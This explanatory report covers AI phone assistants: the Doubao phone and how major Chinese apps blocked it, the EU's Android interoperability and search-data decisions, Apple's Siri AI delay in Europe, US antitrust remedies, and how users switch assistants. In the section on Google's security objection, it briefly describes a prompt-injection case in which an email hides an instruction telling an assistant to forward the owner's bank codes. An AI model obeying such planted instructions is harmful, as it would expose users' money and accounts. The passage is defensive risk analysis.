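ByteDance wanted a phone for the same reason as OpenAI. Android keeps apps separate, so the Doubao app could not see or operate other apps. ByteDance first tried to build Doubao into phones from China's largest manufacturers, according to 虎嗅网's *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026). Manufacturers with their own AI models allowed only limited features and refused access to the core of the system. ZTE's Nubia brand, which sells so few phones that the research firm IDC counts it under "others", agreed to allow more.

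On December 1, 2025, the two companies released the Nubia M153, a prototype with a test version of Doubao's phone assistant. It cost 3,499 yuan, about $500. The first batch of about 30,000 sold out that day, and some resellers asked for ten times the price.

Suppose an owner asked the assistant to find the cheapest offer for a certain pair of shoes. It worked roughly like this:

1. The assistant captured an image of the screen, and an AI model identified the text, buttons and pictures.
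2. The model decided what to do next, such as opening the shopping app Taobao and tapping the search box. The phone then carried out a simulated tap.
3. The assistant looked at the new screen and chose the next step. It continued in this way through Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, comparing prices and collecting coupons.
4. It put the cheapest pair in the basket and left the payment to the owner.

In principle, the assistant could use any app that a person could. The shops did not have to offer a special connection, unlike developers who use Apple's App Intents.

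Android normally prevents one app from tapping inside another. Doubao's assistant could tap inside other apps because it had a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which requires the phone maker's private digital signature. 吕 (2026) explains in *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行* that Android treats an app with that signature as part of the operating system. ByteDance therefore had the system-level access that OpenAI lacks on the iPhone.

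### Why large apps blocked it

On December 3, two days after the release, owners found that WeChat was logging them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. Tencent's WeChat is China's main app for messages and many payments. Banking apps soon showed warnings too. Eight of 23 popular apps eventually restricted the phone, according to 银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (2026). Taobao, the delivery app Meituan, the payment app Alipay and two others did not let owners log in. WeChat, the map app Amap and the ticket app Damai let them log in but blocked the assistant.

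Because of the assistant, some owners could no longer open Taobao, even to shop by hand. ByteDance quickly removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. It also stopped the assistant from handling payments, playing competitive games and collecting rewards that apps offer to active users.

The companies objected mainly on security grounds. In January 2026 Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told employees that sending recordings of people's screens to remote servers was extremely unsafe and irresponsible. Banks worried that an assistant that reads the screen might also capture verification codes, and that a mistaken transfer would be hard to reverse. If money disappears, no established rule determines whether the bank, the customer, the AI company or the phone maker is responsible.

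These are reasonable concerns, but the companies also had money at stake. An assistant that goes straight to the cheapest shoes skips most of the advertisements that help pay for a shopping app. Tencent's treatment of other assistants suggests that competition mattered too. Tencent has agreed to let assistants from Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers work with WeChat, but not ByteDance's, according to 虎嗅网's *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026). The phone makers' assistants send requests to WeChat directly, so they don't need to record the screen. ByteDance has since adopted the same method but is still excluded.

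### The second phone asked for permission

The next Doubao phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on September 16, 2026, from 5,999 yuan. It can use protocols that let an app and an assistant exchange requests directly, without simulated taps. It can still operate apps through the screen, but two days before the launch ByteDance published rules that let other companies refuse. For 30 days, the assistant would operate only ByteDance's apps, the phone's built-in apps and apps whose makers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually treat silence as consent, starting with less risky apps. A company could refuse everything or only certain actions, such as publishing posts or claiming rewards.

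By October 14, companies had refused on behalf of 155 apps. 中国宁波网's *豆包手机助手：主动对银行、支付等金融类应用限制相关的操作能力* (2026) gives this breakdown, in which each company's total includes its affiliates:

| Company | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, the game Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap |
| Kuaishou | 14 | – |
| Meituan | 11 | – |
| Ezviz | 7 | – |
| Others | 34 | Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, DeepSeek, several banks |

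A week later, ByteDance itself limited what the assistant could do in banking, payment and lending apps, whether or not their makers had objected.

吕 tested the phone on its first day of sale, during the notice period, and asked the assistant to order a hot latte. It could not use Taobao's delivery service or JD.com, and suggested Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which ByteDance owns. It chose a branch of Luckin Coffee there and left the payment to 吕. The assistant refused to answer a WeChat message because WeChat might suspend the account. It could call a taxi from Caocao, a ride-hailing company that had agreed to take part.

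The latte order went to Douyin because of the phone. That supports the argument that the device matters, since the company that controls the assistant can steer customers to its own services. This steering may also explain why competitors refuse to cooperate. 伯虎财经's *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026) reports that people joked that the NaviX Ultra was a phone for ByteDance's apps only.

People were still curious about it. The shopping site JD.com took 396,000 reservations, almost twice the roughly 200,000 phones that Nubia planned to make. But not everyone who reserves a phone buys it, and even 200,000 phones would be a tiny number in China.

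### What control of the phone cannot provide

A company that controls the operating system has only partial control over what an assistant can do, which weakens the device argument. On the Doubao phone, ZTE could let the assistant tap any button on the screen, but Tencent could still detect the phone and log its owner out. The maker of an essential app usually has the stronger position in such a dispute. A phone without WeChat is almost useless in China, so an owner who has to choose between WeChat and the assistant will keep WeChat.

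Apple is in a better position than ZTE because few companies could do without the iPhone, but Siri also depends on actions that developers choose to offer. Some developers will agree to offer them for the same reason as Caocao, which is much smaller than its competitor Didi and can gain customers from an assistant that recommends it.

Large companies do accept some assistants. The Chinese AI company StepFun, which is also preparing a phone, has reached agreements with Meituan, Alipay and Didi. Unlike ByteDance, StepFun doesn't run a huge video app that also sells coffee and clothes. For the same reason, OpenAI may find app makers easier to persuade than ByteDance did, at least until it competes with them for advertising or takes a share of their sales.

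Even if app makers allow AI agents, people may not use them much. Uber's finance chief told analysts on November 4, 2026, that agents had booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports similar statements from Airbnb and from DoorDash, which had received perhaps several hundred orders from agents in total.

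Agents therefore accounted for fewer than two in a million of Uber's orders. The number may be too low, because an agent that taps through the app on a customer's phone could look like the customer to Uber. But even if Uber had missed 99 out of every 100 orders from agents, they would still make up only about one in 6,000. A better reason for caution is that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's competing agent, Dots, were new, having both launched in September.

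Uber blamed how little time an agent can save customers, rather than a lack of cooperation. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that half of customers order a ride within 50 seconds and a meal within 90. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that planning a trip does take a long time, but most travelers enjoy looking at photos and comparing homes. Both men have an interest in keeping customers in their own apps, though their explanations are plausible.

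Meta's figures look very different from Uber's. More than a quarter of Muse's users had bought something through it by late October, but they had chosen to sign up for an agent, whereas Uber's figure covers all its customers. An agent also has more to offer in comparing prices for a washing machine, which can take an evening and which few people enjoy, than in ordering a taxi.

Finding the cheapest pair of shoes is one such task, and the first Doubao phone could do it across several shops. But when an assistant compares prices this easily, a shop that charges more loses the sale. Taobao and Pinduoduo were among the first apps to block the phone. App makers may therefore resist assistants most on the tasks where people would find them most useful.

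## Rules that open phones to rival assistants

Doubao could operate other apps on the Nubia phone because ZTE allowed it. In the European Union, an assistant maker may no longer need such permission. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let outside developers use its operating system's features for free and as effectively as its own services do.

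On July 16, 2026, the Commission issued a decision setting out what this means for AI assistants on Android. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is legally binding but not a finding that Google broke the law, so it carries no fine. The proceedings took less than six months, whereas Google's appeals against the 2018 Android antitrust decision continued until two weeks before the new decision. Bruegel (2026), a research institute in Brussels, had argued that the April draft of the measures, if enforced, would prevent a monopoly in AI services and avoid another long antitrust case.

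### What Google must open on Android

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. According to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's questions and answers about Google's parent company, Gemini had almost exclusive use of many of Android's most important features for assistants. The Commission's decision covers eleven features.

| Purpose | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Google may require certification |
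|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the assistant | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Appear over whatever is on the screen | No |
| | Wake word | Answer to its own name, even when the display is off | No |
| Context | App data stored on the phone | Search the data of several apps in one place | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on the screen or location | Yes |
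| | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out actions that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Operate apps through their screens in a separate window | Yes |
| | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Android's built-in AI models | Use them on the same terms as Google's services | No |
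| | Other AI models on the phone | Install and run its own models | No |
| | Background execution | Keep working while the owner does something else | No |

The rules on which features can require certification are sometimes surprising. Google can require it of an assistant that turns off Bluetooth but not of one that listens through the microphone, though the owner must consent to both.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts twelve features, while the Commission counts eleven. The counts seem to differ because the Commission treats access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, as part of structured integration.

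Under the decision, Google has to provide all this on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own Pixels. It cannot add needless steps for people who use a rival assistant, and it has to give rivals new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them. It also cannot reserve the features for the default assistant, so someone could leave Gemini on the side button and still call another assistant by name.

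Others besides large AI companies are interested in the decision. Home Assistant, an open-source project for controlling lights and other household devices, welcomed it in *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026). The Commission had consulted the project's Android developer.

### Booking a taxi by voice

Suppose someone is cooking, with an Android phone on the other side of the kitchen, and wants ChatGPT to book a taxi to a friend's new flat. The decision affects each stage of the task:

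1. **Waking the assistant.** Gemini responds to "Hey Google" when the display is off. To use ChatGPT, the owner has to wash their hands and pick up the phone. After the change, ChatGPT could have a wake word that works in the same way.
2. **Finding the address.** If the friend sent it in a message, the owner now has to copy it into ChatGPT. ChatGPT will be able to search for it among the data apps store on the phone, provided that the messaging app and the owner allow this.
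3. **Making the booking.** ChatGPT can now book only through an online account that the owner has connected, if the taxi company supports that. It will be able to use a booking action in the taxi app on the phone. If the app offers none, ChatGPT could open it in a separate window and tap through it as a person would.
4. **Following up.** Android limits what apps can do when nobody is looking at them. ChatGPT will get the same freedom as Google's apps to keep working, so it could announce that the driver is outside.

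Some phones already allow part of this. Perplexity answers to a spoken phrase on the Galaxy S26, for example, but only because Samsung chose to work with it. The decision would let other assistants do the same without a separate deal with each manufacturer.

The taxi company can still decline to offer a booking action or share its app's data, because the decision binds Google and not the makers of other apps. Screen automation requires neither, but WeChat and Taobao blocked an assistant that operated their apps this way on the Doubao phone.

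### When the changes take effect

Reports of the deadline differ because the Commission gave more than one date. Its press release says users will start to benefit in July 2027, but Google is legally required to make the changes in the next major version, Android 18, and no later than August 1, 2027.

Google has until August 1, 2028, a year longer than for the other functions, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Wolters Kluwer applies the 2028 date to wake words in general, but the Commission's page applies it only to this simultaneous use. People should therefore be able to wake ChatGPT by name in 2027, but may have to wait until 2028 to have both ChatGPT and Gemini listening.

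The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027. The delay of several months matters because the market changes so quickly. Many Android phones also receive new versions late or never, so some owners may wait past the deadline.

### Google's security objection

Google appealed on September 29, 2026. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the company challenged both the Android decision and a parallel one on search data at the EU's General Court. Oliver Bethell, who heads Google's competition work, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other companies' services.

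An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision. Google asked the court for interim measures, but the statement quoted in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) justifies that request only for the search data. The Android deadlines still apply unless the court or the Commission changes them.

The security objection is serious, because an assistant that can read messages and tap inside apps could do great damage if its maker were dishonest or somebody tricked it. A scammer might hide an instruction in an email telling the assistant to forward the owner's bank codes, and a badly designed assistant might obey. Gemini faces the same danger, but Google can test and fix Gemini. It has much less control over an assistant from a company it barely knows.

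In response, the Commission relies partly on consent. Owners decide which assistants may use which features, and EU privacy and security law still applies. But owners can't judge how easily an assistant built in good faith can be manipulated, so consent is weak protection against that risk. Google may therefore limit the five most sensitive features to assistants that meet published standards of privacy, security and integrity. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google. Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027, and start accepting applications on May 1. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

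*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, had called for something similar in April. It proposed open access to ordinary app features but certification for deep access to the system. The certificate, however, would be based on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act rather than on a program run by Google.

Wolters Kluwer's main criticism is also of Google's role. The five restricted features include most of what an assistant needs to understand a request and act on it, and Google will help decide which of its competitors get them. Some of the criteria are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no simple test can establish. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm.

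The April draft would have required Google to publish monthly progress reports. Under the final version, most reports become public only if the Commission asks, so outsiders will find it harder to see whether Google is treating rivals fairly. Wolters Kluwer argues that the Commission will therefore have to find problems itself instead of relying on competitors to notice them and complain.

A four-week assessment would hardly hurt OpenAI, which can afford lawyers and security tests. Vague standards are a greater threat to a small developer, who might spend months trying to satisfy them. The wording of Google's draft terms in February will be the first good indication of how much control it intends to keep.

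### Search data for rival chatbots

The parallel decision concerns records of what people search for on Google, which results they see and which they click. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to anonymise this data and share it with other search engines. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data explains that chatbots that search the web also qualify for it. An assistant asked whether the trains are running needs to find a current page, and records of past searches help identify which pages are useful.

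Google's earlier offer under this rule excluded such chatbots and removed 90% to 100% of unique queries from the data, and almost nobody took it up. Google must start sharing the fuller data in January 2027.

The conditions are strict:

- A company may use the data to improve its search, but not to train general-purpose AI models or target advertisements.
- It must have had an average of at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU over the past year.
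- It must have offered search in the EU for two years. A company founded less than two years ago can qualify if it has raised more than €50 million.
- It receives each record at least seven days after the search, and can have access for no more than five years.

PPC Land, which reviewed the full text of the decision, notes that the price depends on Google's cost of sharing the data rather than the value Google places on it.

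Bethell objected that people ask Google about illnesses and relationships, and that sharing such queries would do "irreversible harm to user privacy". The Commission requires Google to delete account names, internet addresses and exact times, and to remove queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names. Each remaining user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group will have at least 29,000 people.

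These groups make it hard to identify someone from their location or phone. They help less when the query itself identifies the person, as a question about the only midwife in a small town might, even if every word in it is common. The Commission relies on contracts and yearly audits to reduce the remaining risk. These measures should work on companies that intend to follow the rules, but they cannot undo the damage if someone steals the data.

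The benefit to assistants may be modest. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would improve Bing only slightly, although chatbots may use the data differently. Even a rival that caught up with Gemini would still have to overcome the default.

### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

Apple introduced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and announced the same day that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames EU regulators, saying they rejected every solution Apple proposed over several months.

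Apple's complaint concerns the same duty Google faces on Android. If Siri AI can read messages and act inside apps, other assistants must be able to do so too. Apple said the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would give any assistant direct access to people's data without essential protections, as Chan (2026) reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Apple had designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to give other assistants access to the iPhone's features. It proposed to phase in its solution over 18 months.

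The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision to hold back Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA forbids a new product. He said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* quotes a similar statement that Apple had not developed proposals that complied with the law.

The two sides may be describing the same proposal. If Apple had released Siri AI immediately and opened its features to rivals in stages over 18 months, Apple could call that a gradual rollout and the Commission could call it an exemption. Regnier objected that rival assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen in the meantime. Experience with search defaults gives some support to that concern, because people who use one product for months often stay with it.

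Siri AI is available in the EU on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset because the gatekeeper rules do not cover their operating systems (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the launch remained blocked afterwards. In August Apple still had no launch date for iPhones and iPads, and it released iOS 27 in September without Siri AI in the EU.

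The July decision on Android, which lets Google require certification for five features, suggests a possible compromise. In an earlier decision about how iPhones work with other companies' devices, the Commission had held that Apple could not choose which outsiders received access. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission most likely allowed certification for Android because it considers AI agents riskier than connected devices such as headphones. Apple could ask for the same treatment, but it would still have to open Siri AI's features to certified rivals, which it may not want to do.

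The dispute also shows that an equal-access rule can leave everyone with less. Google had already released Gemini across Europe, so it could comply only by giving rivals more access or taking features away from its own users. Apple had not yet released Siri AI on European iPhones, and it avoided having to share the new features by holding them back. iPhone owners in the EU can still use ChatGPT, but neither ChatGPT nor Siri can do for them what Siri AI does for Americans.

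### What American courts have done

American courts have concentrated on contracts. After finding in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized search, Judge Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. He applied them to the Gemini app as well, because he did not want Google to carry its dominance in search over to AI. Google may no longer:

- make a phone company take Gemini in order to get the Play Store or another Google app,
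- make payments for one app, such as Google Search, depend on the placement of another, such as Gemini,
- make payments depend on keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year,
- prevent a partner from putting a competing AI product on the same device.

Google can still pay for Gemini to be preinstalled or prominently placed. Mehta thought a ban on payments would badly hurt the phone makers and browser developers that rely on them. He also refused to require choice screens. In December 2025 he limited default deals, including those for AI apps, to one year.

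Under these rules, Google can still pay Samsung every month to include Gemini, but it cannot pay Samsung to leave out ChatGPT. Their contract already allowed other assistants, so the ban probably changed little on Galaxy phones. It mainly stops Google from negotiating the stricter terms it once had for search. The one-year limit gives OpenAI a chance each year to make Samsung a better offer, but Google can use its search revenue to outbid OpenAI.

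In January 2026, Google appealed the finding that it had broken the law and asked to postpone the judgment's requirement that it share data with American competitors. The Justice Department and most of the states in the case filed their own appeal in February. The appeals could end the remedies or make them stricter.

Elon Musk's xAI is trying to use the same body of law against Apple and OpenAI. It sued them in federal court in Texas in August 2025, arguing that ChatGPT's place in Siri gave it an advantage no other chatbot could get, and that Apple also favored ChatGPT in the App Store. The court denied the companies' request to dismiss the suit that autumn, and the case continued into 2026.

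To win on the first point, xAI would have to show that the deal kept rivals from reaching a substantial number of users. OpenAI's evidence that few people used ChatGPT through Siri and Apple's refusal to promise OpenAI exclusivity both make that harder. But Apple did not add Grok, so xAI can argue that ChatGPT's position was exclusive in practice.

### Which part of the device argument each remedy attacks

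Regulators can interfere with the last two steps of the device argument, in which the phone maker controls how convenient each assistant is to use and its own assistant succeeds.

| Remedy | Use for assistants so far | What it attacks | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive deals | US judgment on Gemini contracts | Step 4, that one favored assistant will win the phone's users | The phone maker's choice of default |
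| Choice screen | None under the US judgment or the EU's Android decision | Step 3, the phone maker's control of the default | Any advantage in access or personal context |
| Equal system-level access | EU decision on Android | Step 3, the phone maker's control of access and personal context | Preinstallation and the default |

A ban on exclusive deals gives a company such as Samsung more freedom to decide what goes on its phones. That helps rivals only if Samsung wants to work with them. The ban doesn't stop Apple from promoting Siri on the iPhone, because Apple needs no contract to favor its own product.

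Equal access has a different weakness, because the Commission says phone makers may still preinstall apps and choose defaults. A new Galaxy phone could therefore still open Gemini with the side button after August 2027. People who already rely on ChatGPT would gain a lot, because ChatGPT could then do what Gemini does. But someone who has never thought about assistants would probably press the button and get Gemini, as before.

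Since December 2025, when a new competition law took full effect in Japan, iPhone owners there have been able to assign the side button to another company's voice assistant. But that assistant does not get Siri's access to messages and apps.

A choice screen would most affect people who have no favorite but recognize one of the names on the list. Choice screens barely changed which search engines people used in Europe, but they helped Yandex in Russia, where people already knew it. ChatGPT is at least as familiar to many phone owners as Gemini, so the Russian result may better predict how a choice screen for assistants would turn out.

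The DMA provides for assistant choice screens only where the Commission has designated the gatekeeper's assistant as a service the rules cover. The Commission's July 2026 list of designated Google services includes Search, Chrome and Android, but not Gemini or Google Assistant. An Android owner in the EU therefore chooses a search engine and a browser when setting up a phone, but the phone's maker still chooses the assistant.

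## How choosing an assistant differs from choosing a phone

Even when the phone's maker chooses the assistant, the owner can install another one the same day and keep both, so the maker of an assistant can lose a user as soon as the next question. Few people keep both an iPhone and an Android phone. Someone who buys an iPhone usually uses it for years without also using Android, so Apple only has to win that customer once every few years.

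### How many assistants people use

The most detailed evidence comes from Zou's survey of June 2026. It covered 1,999 American adults who had used at least one assistant in the past month. Zou recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Younger and better-educated Americans use AI more than others, so Zou weighted the answers to match the age and education of the country's AI users, not all adults. The weighting changed little; for example, it lowered the share whose main assistant was ChatGPT from 59.6% to 58.2%.

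The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it and gives the share of each assistant's users who had made it their main assistant. The margins of error in the other columns are at most 2.3 points.

| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who made it their main one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
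| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% | 6% |

The shares for past-month use add up to 292%, so the average person had used almost three assistants in the past month. At least 63% must have used both ChatGPT and Gemini, because the shares for those two add up to 163%.

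Four in five people had tried a second assistant, but when Zou asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, only about 43% named different assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, but it was the main assistant overall for only 7% of people. People can choose an assistant for each task, such as ChatGPT for a recipe and Claude for repairing a spreadsheet, whereas hardly anyone carries one phone for photos and another for maps.

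Zou also asked people to rate their reasons for using their main assistant on a five-point scale. Claude's main users gave the highest rating to how well it suited them (4.0) and the lowest to habit (3.3). Gemini's main users gave the lowest rating to the difficulty of switching (2.9), yet only 38% of them divided their tasks between assistants, compared with 51% of Claude's main users. They seem to stay with Gemini because they see no reason to look elsewhere, like the Google users Allcott and colleagues studied. These ratings are only a rough guide, though, because people may not notice their own habits.

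People who mainly used Gemini were also older, averaging 42, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 33 for Claude. As a check, Zou reweighted the sample to match all American adults, which gave more weight to older and less-educated people. ChatGPT's share as main assistant fell to 52% and Gemini's rose to about 31%. Zou rejects this weighting as a description of today's AI users, and it leaves an effective sample of only about 620 people. But a default should have the most influence on people who have not yet tried an assistant, and if they resemble the older users in the survey, Gemini may do better among them than it has so far.

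The survey probably overstates how many assistants the average user tries, because people who take online surveys are likely to be more curious about websites and apps than most. Zou also works for Profound, which helps brands track how AI assistants describe them and has more to sell when the market has several assistants.

Data from 2025 suggest much less overlap. Moore and Moore (2025) report in *State of Consumer AI 2025* that for most of that year, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large AI provider. They work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and take many of their figures from Yipit, which tracks what panels of consumers do online and what they buy.

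Part of the gap may arise because one figure covers a month and the other a week. Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a user in Zou's survey but would appear in the weekly figure only about one week in four. On Zou's figures, at least 73% of ChatGPT's users had also used Gemini that month. If each of them opened it on only one day, about 17% of ChatGPT's users would have opened it in a given week (73% × 7/30). That is still well above 10%, so something else must differ too.

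Gemini had far more users by June 2026 than for most of 2025. Tracking visits can also miss questions that people ask through a phone's side button, and some survey respondents may have counted the AI answers in Google Search as Gemini. Given these differences, both findings can be roughly right. Many people have a second assistant but use it so rarely that a weekly count misses most of these people.

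People are also much less willing to pay for several assistants than to use them. Moore and Moore cite Yipit's estimate that only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the programming tool Cursor. Free plans make it easier to use several, and their limits may encourage it, since someone who reaches the limit in one app can continue in another.

### What it costs to change

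An iPhone 17 cost $799 in June 2026, according to *Siri AI Is Great For Apple To Maintain Competitiveness* (Sohail, 2026). An Apple Watch works only with an iPhone, so an owner who moves to Android also needs a new watch. Installing ChatGPT or Claude, by contrast, is free, takes a few minutes and leaves the old assistant in place.

People also choose a phone less often than they choose an assistant. In the year to March 2026, 39% of iPhone buyers had kept their previous phone for at least three years and 33% for two years or less, according to PhoneArena's *The one reason why some iPhone users should upgrade*. If people replace their phones every two and a half years, and 8% change systems each time (the British survey's figure), about 3% change systems in a year.

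People leave AI assistants much faster than they leave phones. Moore and Moore report that ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, kept 50% of its desktop users after twelve months, and Gemini kept 25%. Most people keep a phone for longer than that. Some of those who left probably moved to the mobile app or stopped using assistants, so these figures do not measure switching between competitors.

Trying an assistant is free, so people can discover that they like one they had not expected to. An iPhone owner can try Claude right away but has to buy or borrow a phone to try Android. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who knew Claude but didn't use it ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. That 35-point gap was the largest for any assistant, and ChatGPT's was 24 points. People who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it, so using it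 did not necessarily cause the whole gap.

### Memories and old conversations

Switching to a new assistant could become harder as the current one learns more about its user. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations, including details the user never asked it to save. In OpenAI's own tests of a 2026 upgrade to this memory, ChatGPT's recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and its success in following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Someone who has told ChatGPT about a nut allergy, two children and a kitchen renovation would have to explain it all again to a new assistant.

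Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding a person over time, and less from network size alone. Phones, by contrast, became more useful as other people bought them and developers wrote more apps. An assistant's memory is valuable mainly to the person it describes. If that person can move the memory to another assistant, one with few users can offer the same benefit as one with many.

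Several companies introduced tools in 2026 for moving a user's data from one assistant to another. Anthropic offered one for moving memories to Claude around the time of that spring's campaign against ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*. On March 26, Google announced tools for importing both memories and whole conversations into Gemini (Sanglaji, *Make the switch*, 2026). It was still promoting them in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026).

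Moving from ChatGPT to Gemini works like this, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*:

1. The user opens the import page in Gemini's settings and copies a prepared prompt.
2. They paste the prompt into ChatGPT, which writes out what it remembers about them.
3. They paste that answer into Gemini, which saves the details for later conversations.
4. To bring whole conversations too, they ask ChatGPT for an export and upload it to Gemini as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB. This can take up to a day.

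Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* describes the same copy-and-paste method for memories and advertises that it takes less than a minute. It works on free accounts, and people can also export their memories from Claude. But Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The memory of the user's nut allergy might therefore be lost, although they can add it again by hand.

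Google's tool also does not work in the EEA, Switzerland or Britain, or with work and school accounts. People who import years of chats share their contents with a second company, and Google uses imported conversations to train its AI models.

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a partial answer to that problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, wrote a free program called Selective Memory that reads exported ChatGPT or Claude conversations on the user's own computer. It flags conversations that may concern sensitive subjects such as health or money, and the user decides which to remove before uploading the rest. Installing the program takes some technical skill, so it is more of a demonstration for AI companies than a tool for most users.

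A common file format would help too, because each company could then read the others' exports without special preparation. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on moving personal data between services, has published a specification for one, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. Yet the group's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that companies still have a financial incentive to use people's data to trap them. An assistant maker trying to grow has good reason to make imports easy, but much less reason to make its exports complete.

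For now, switching assistants seems easy. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* points out that chatbots work fine without any memory of the user. Many people who left ChatGPT in March presumably did so despite having long histories there. Tools that copy a user's memory to another assistant also leave the original in place, which makes it easier to keep two assistants that both have a memory of the user.

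### Linked accounts

An assistant becomes more useful when its user connects it to other services. Moore and Moore report that in 2025 OpenAI let people link ChatGPT to Google's and Microsoft's office software, Slack and several other work apps. The import tools move memories and conversations but not these connections, so someone who changes assistants has to log in to each service and give permission again.

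That takes a few minutes per account, and the mail and files stay with Google or Microsoft, where a new assistant can often access them. People may lose more by switching when one company owns both the assistant and the accounts. Gemini can use a person's Gmail, Google Photos and Search history if they allow it, as Sanglaji explains. Someone leaving Gemini for Claude can take their old conversations but may lose the use of some of those records.

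This advantage comes from an account, and the account works on any phone. An iPhone owner who has kept their mail and photos with Google for fifteen years may get more from Gemini than an Android owner who uses Google for little besides apps.

Recurring tasks may eventually be harder to move to a new assistant than memories or accounts. Suppose an agent orders a household's groceries every Thursday, makes only the substitutions the family accepts, and skips the order during school holidays. Transferring a list of remembered facts would not recreate that arrangement, and a mistake could leave the family without dinner. Few people use agents this way yet, so nobody knows how much such routines would discourage them from switching.

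### Agents that run in the cloud

A phone's processor, screen and software determine much of what its owner can do with it, but an AI agent may need little from the device. Ben Thompson made this argument in a June 2026 Stratechery essay, where he also judged Siri good enough for Apple's customers.

He starts from the fact that using a computer has nearly always meant interacting with it. A watch or a pair of glasses is awkward for anything that takes more than a few seconds, so people reach for their phone. An agent could change this, because its user can state a task in a few seconds and leave the agent to work for hours. The work happens on a server, partly because agents need more memory than a small device has. The device only passes on the request and, later, the result.

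Thompson's example is Project Solara, which Microsoft presented at its developer conference that month. Microsoft imagines people surrounded by devices that do little on their own and connect them to agents in the cloud. Microsoft has no phone operating system, so it would benefit if the choice of phone stopped mattering. Thompson calls the project "vaporware", a product that a company talks about but may never sell.

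If agents do work this way, the side button will matter less. It saves a few seconds, which is useful when someone wants a timer but makes little difference when an agent will spend an hour comparing insurance policies. The quality of the result matters more for the longer task.

Thompson also gives the main reason to doubt that this will happen soon for consumers. Microsoft intends Solara for businesses, which already keep the documents, mail and calendars that an agent needs in systems they control. A consumer's information is scattered among many services. Thompson thinks only Apple and Google could bring it together, Apple on the iPhone and Google more through its cloud services.

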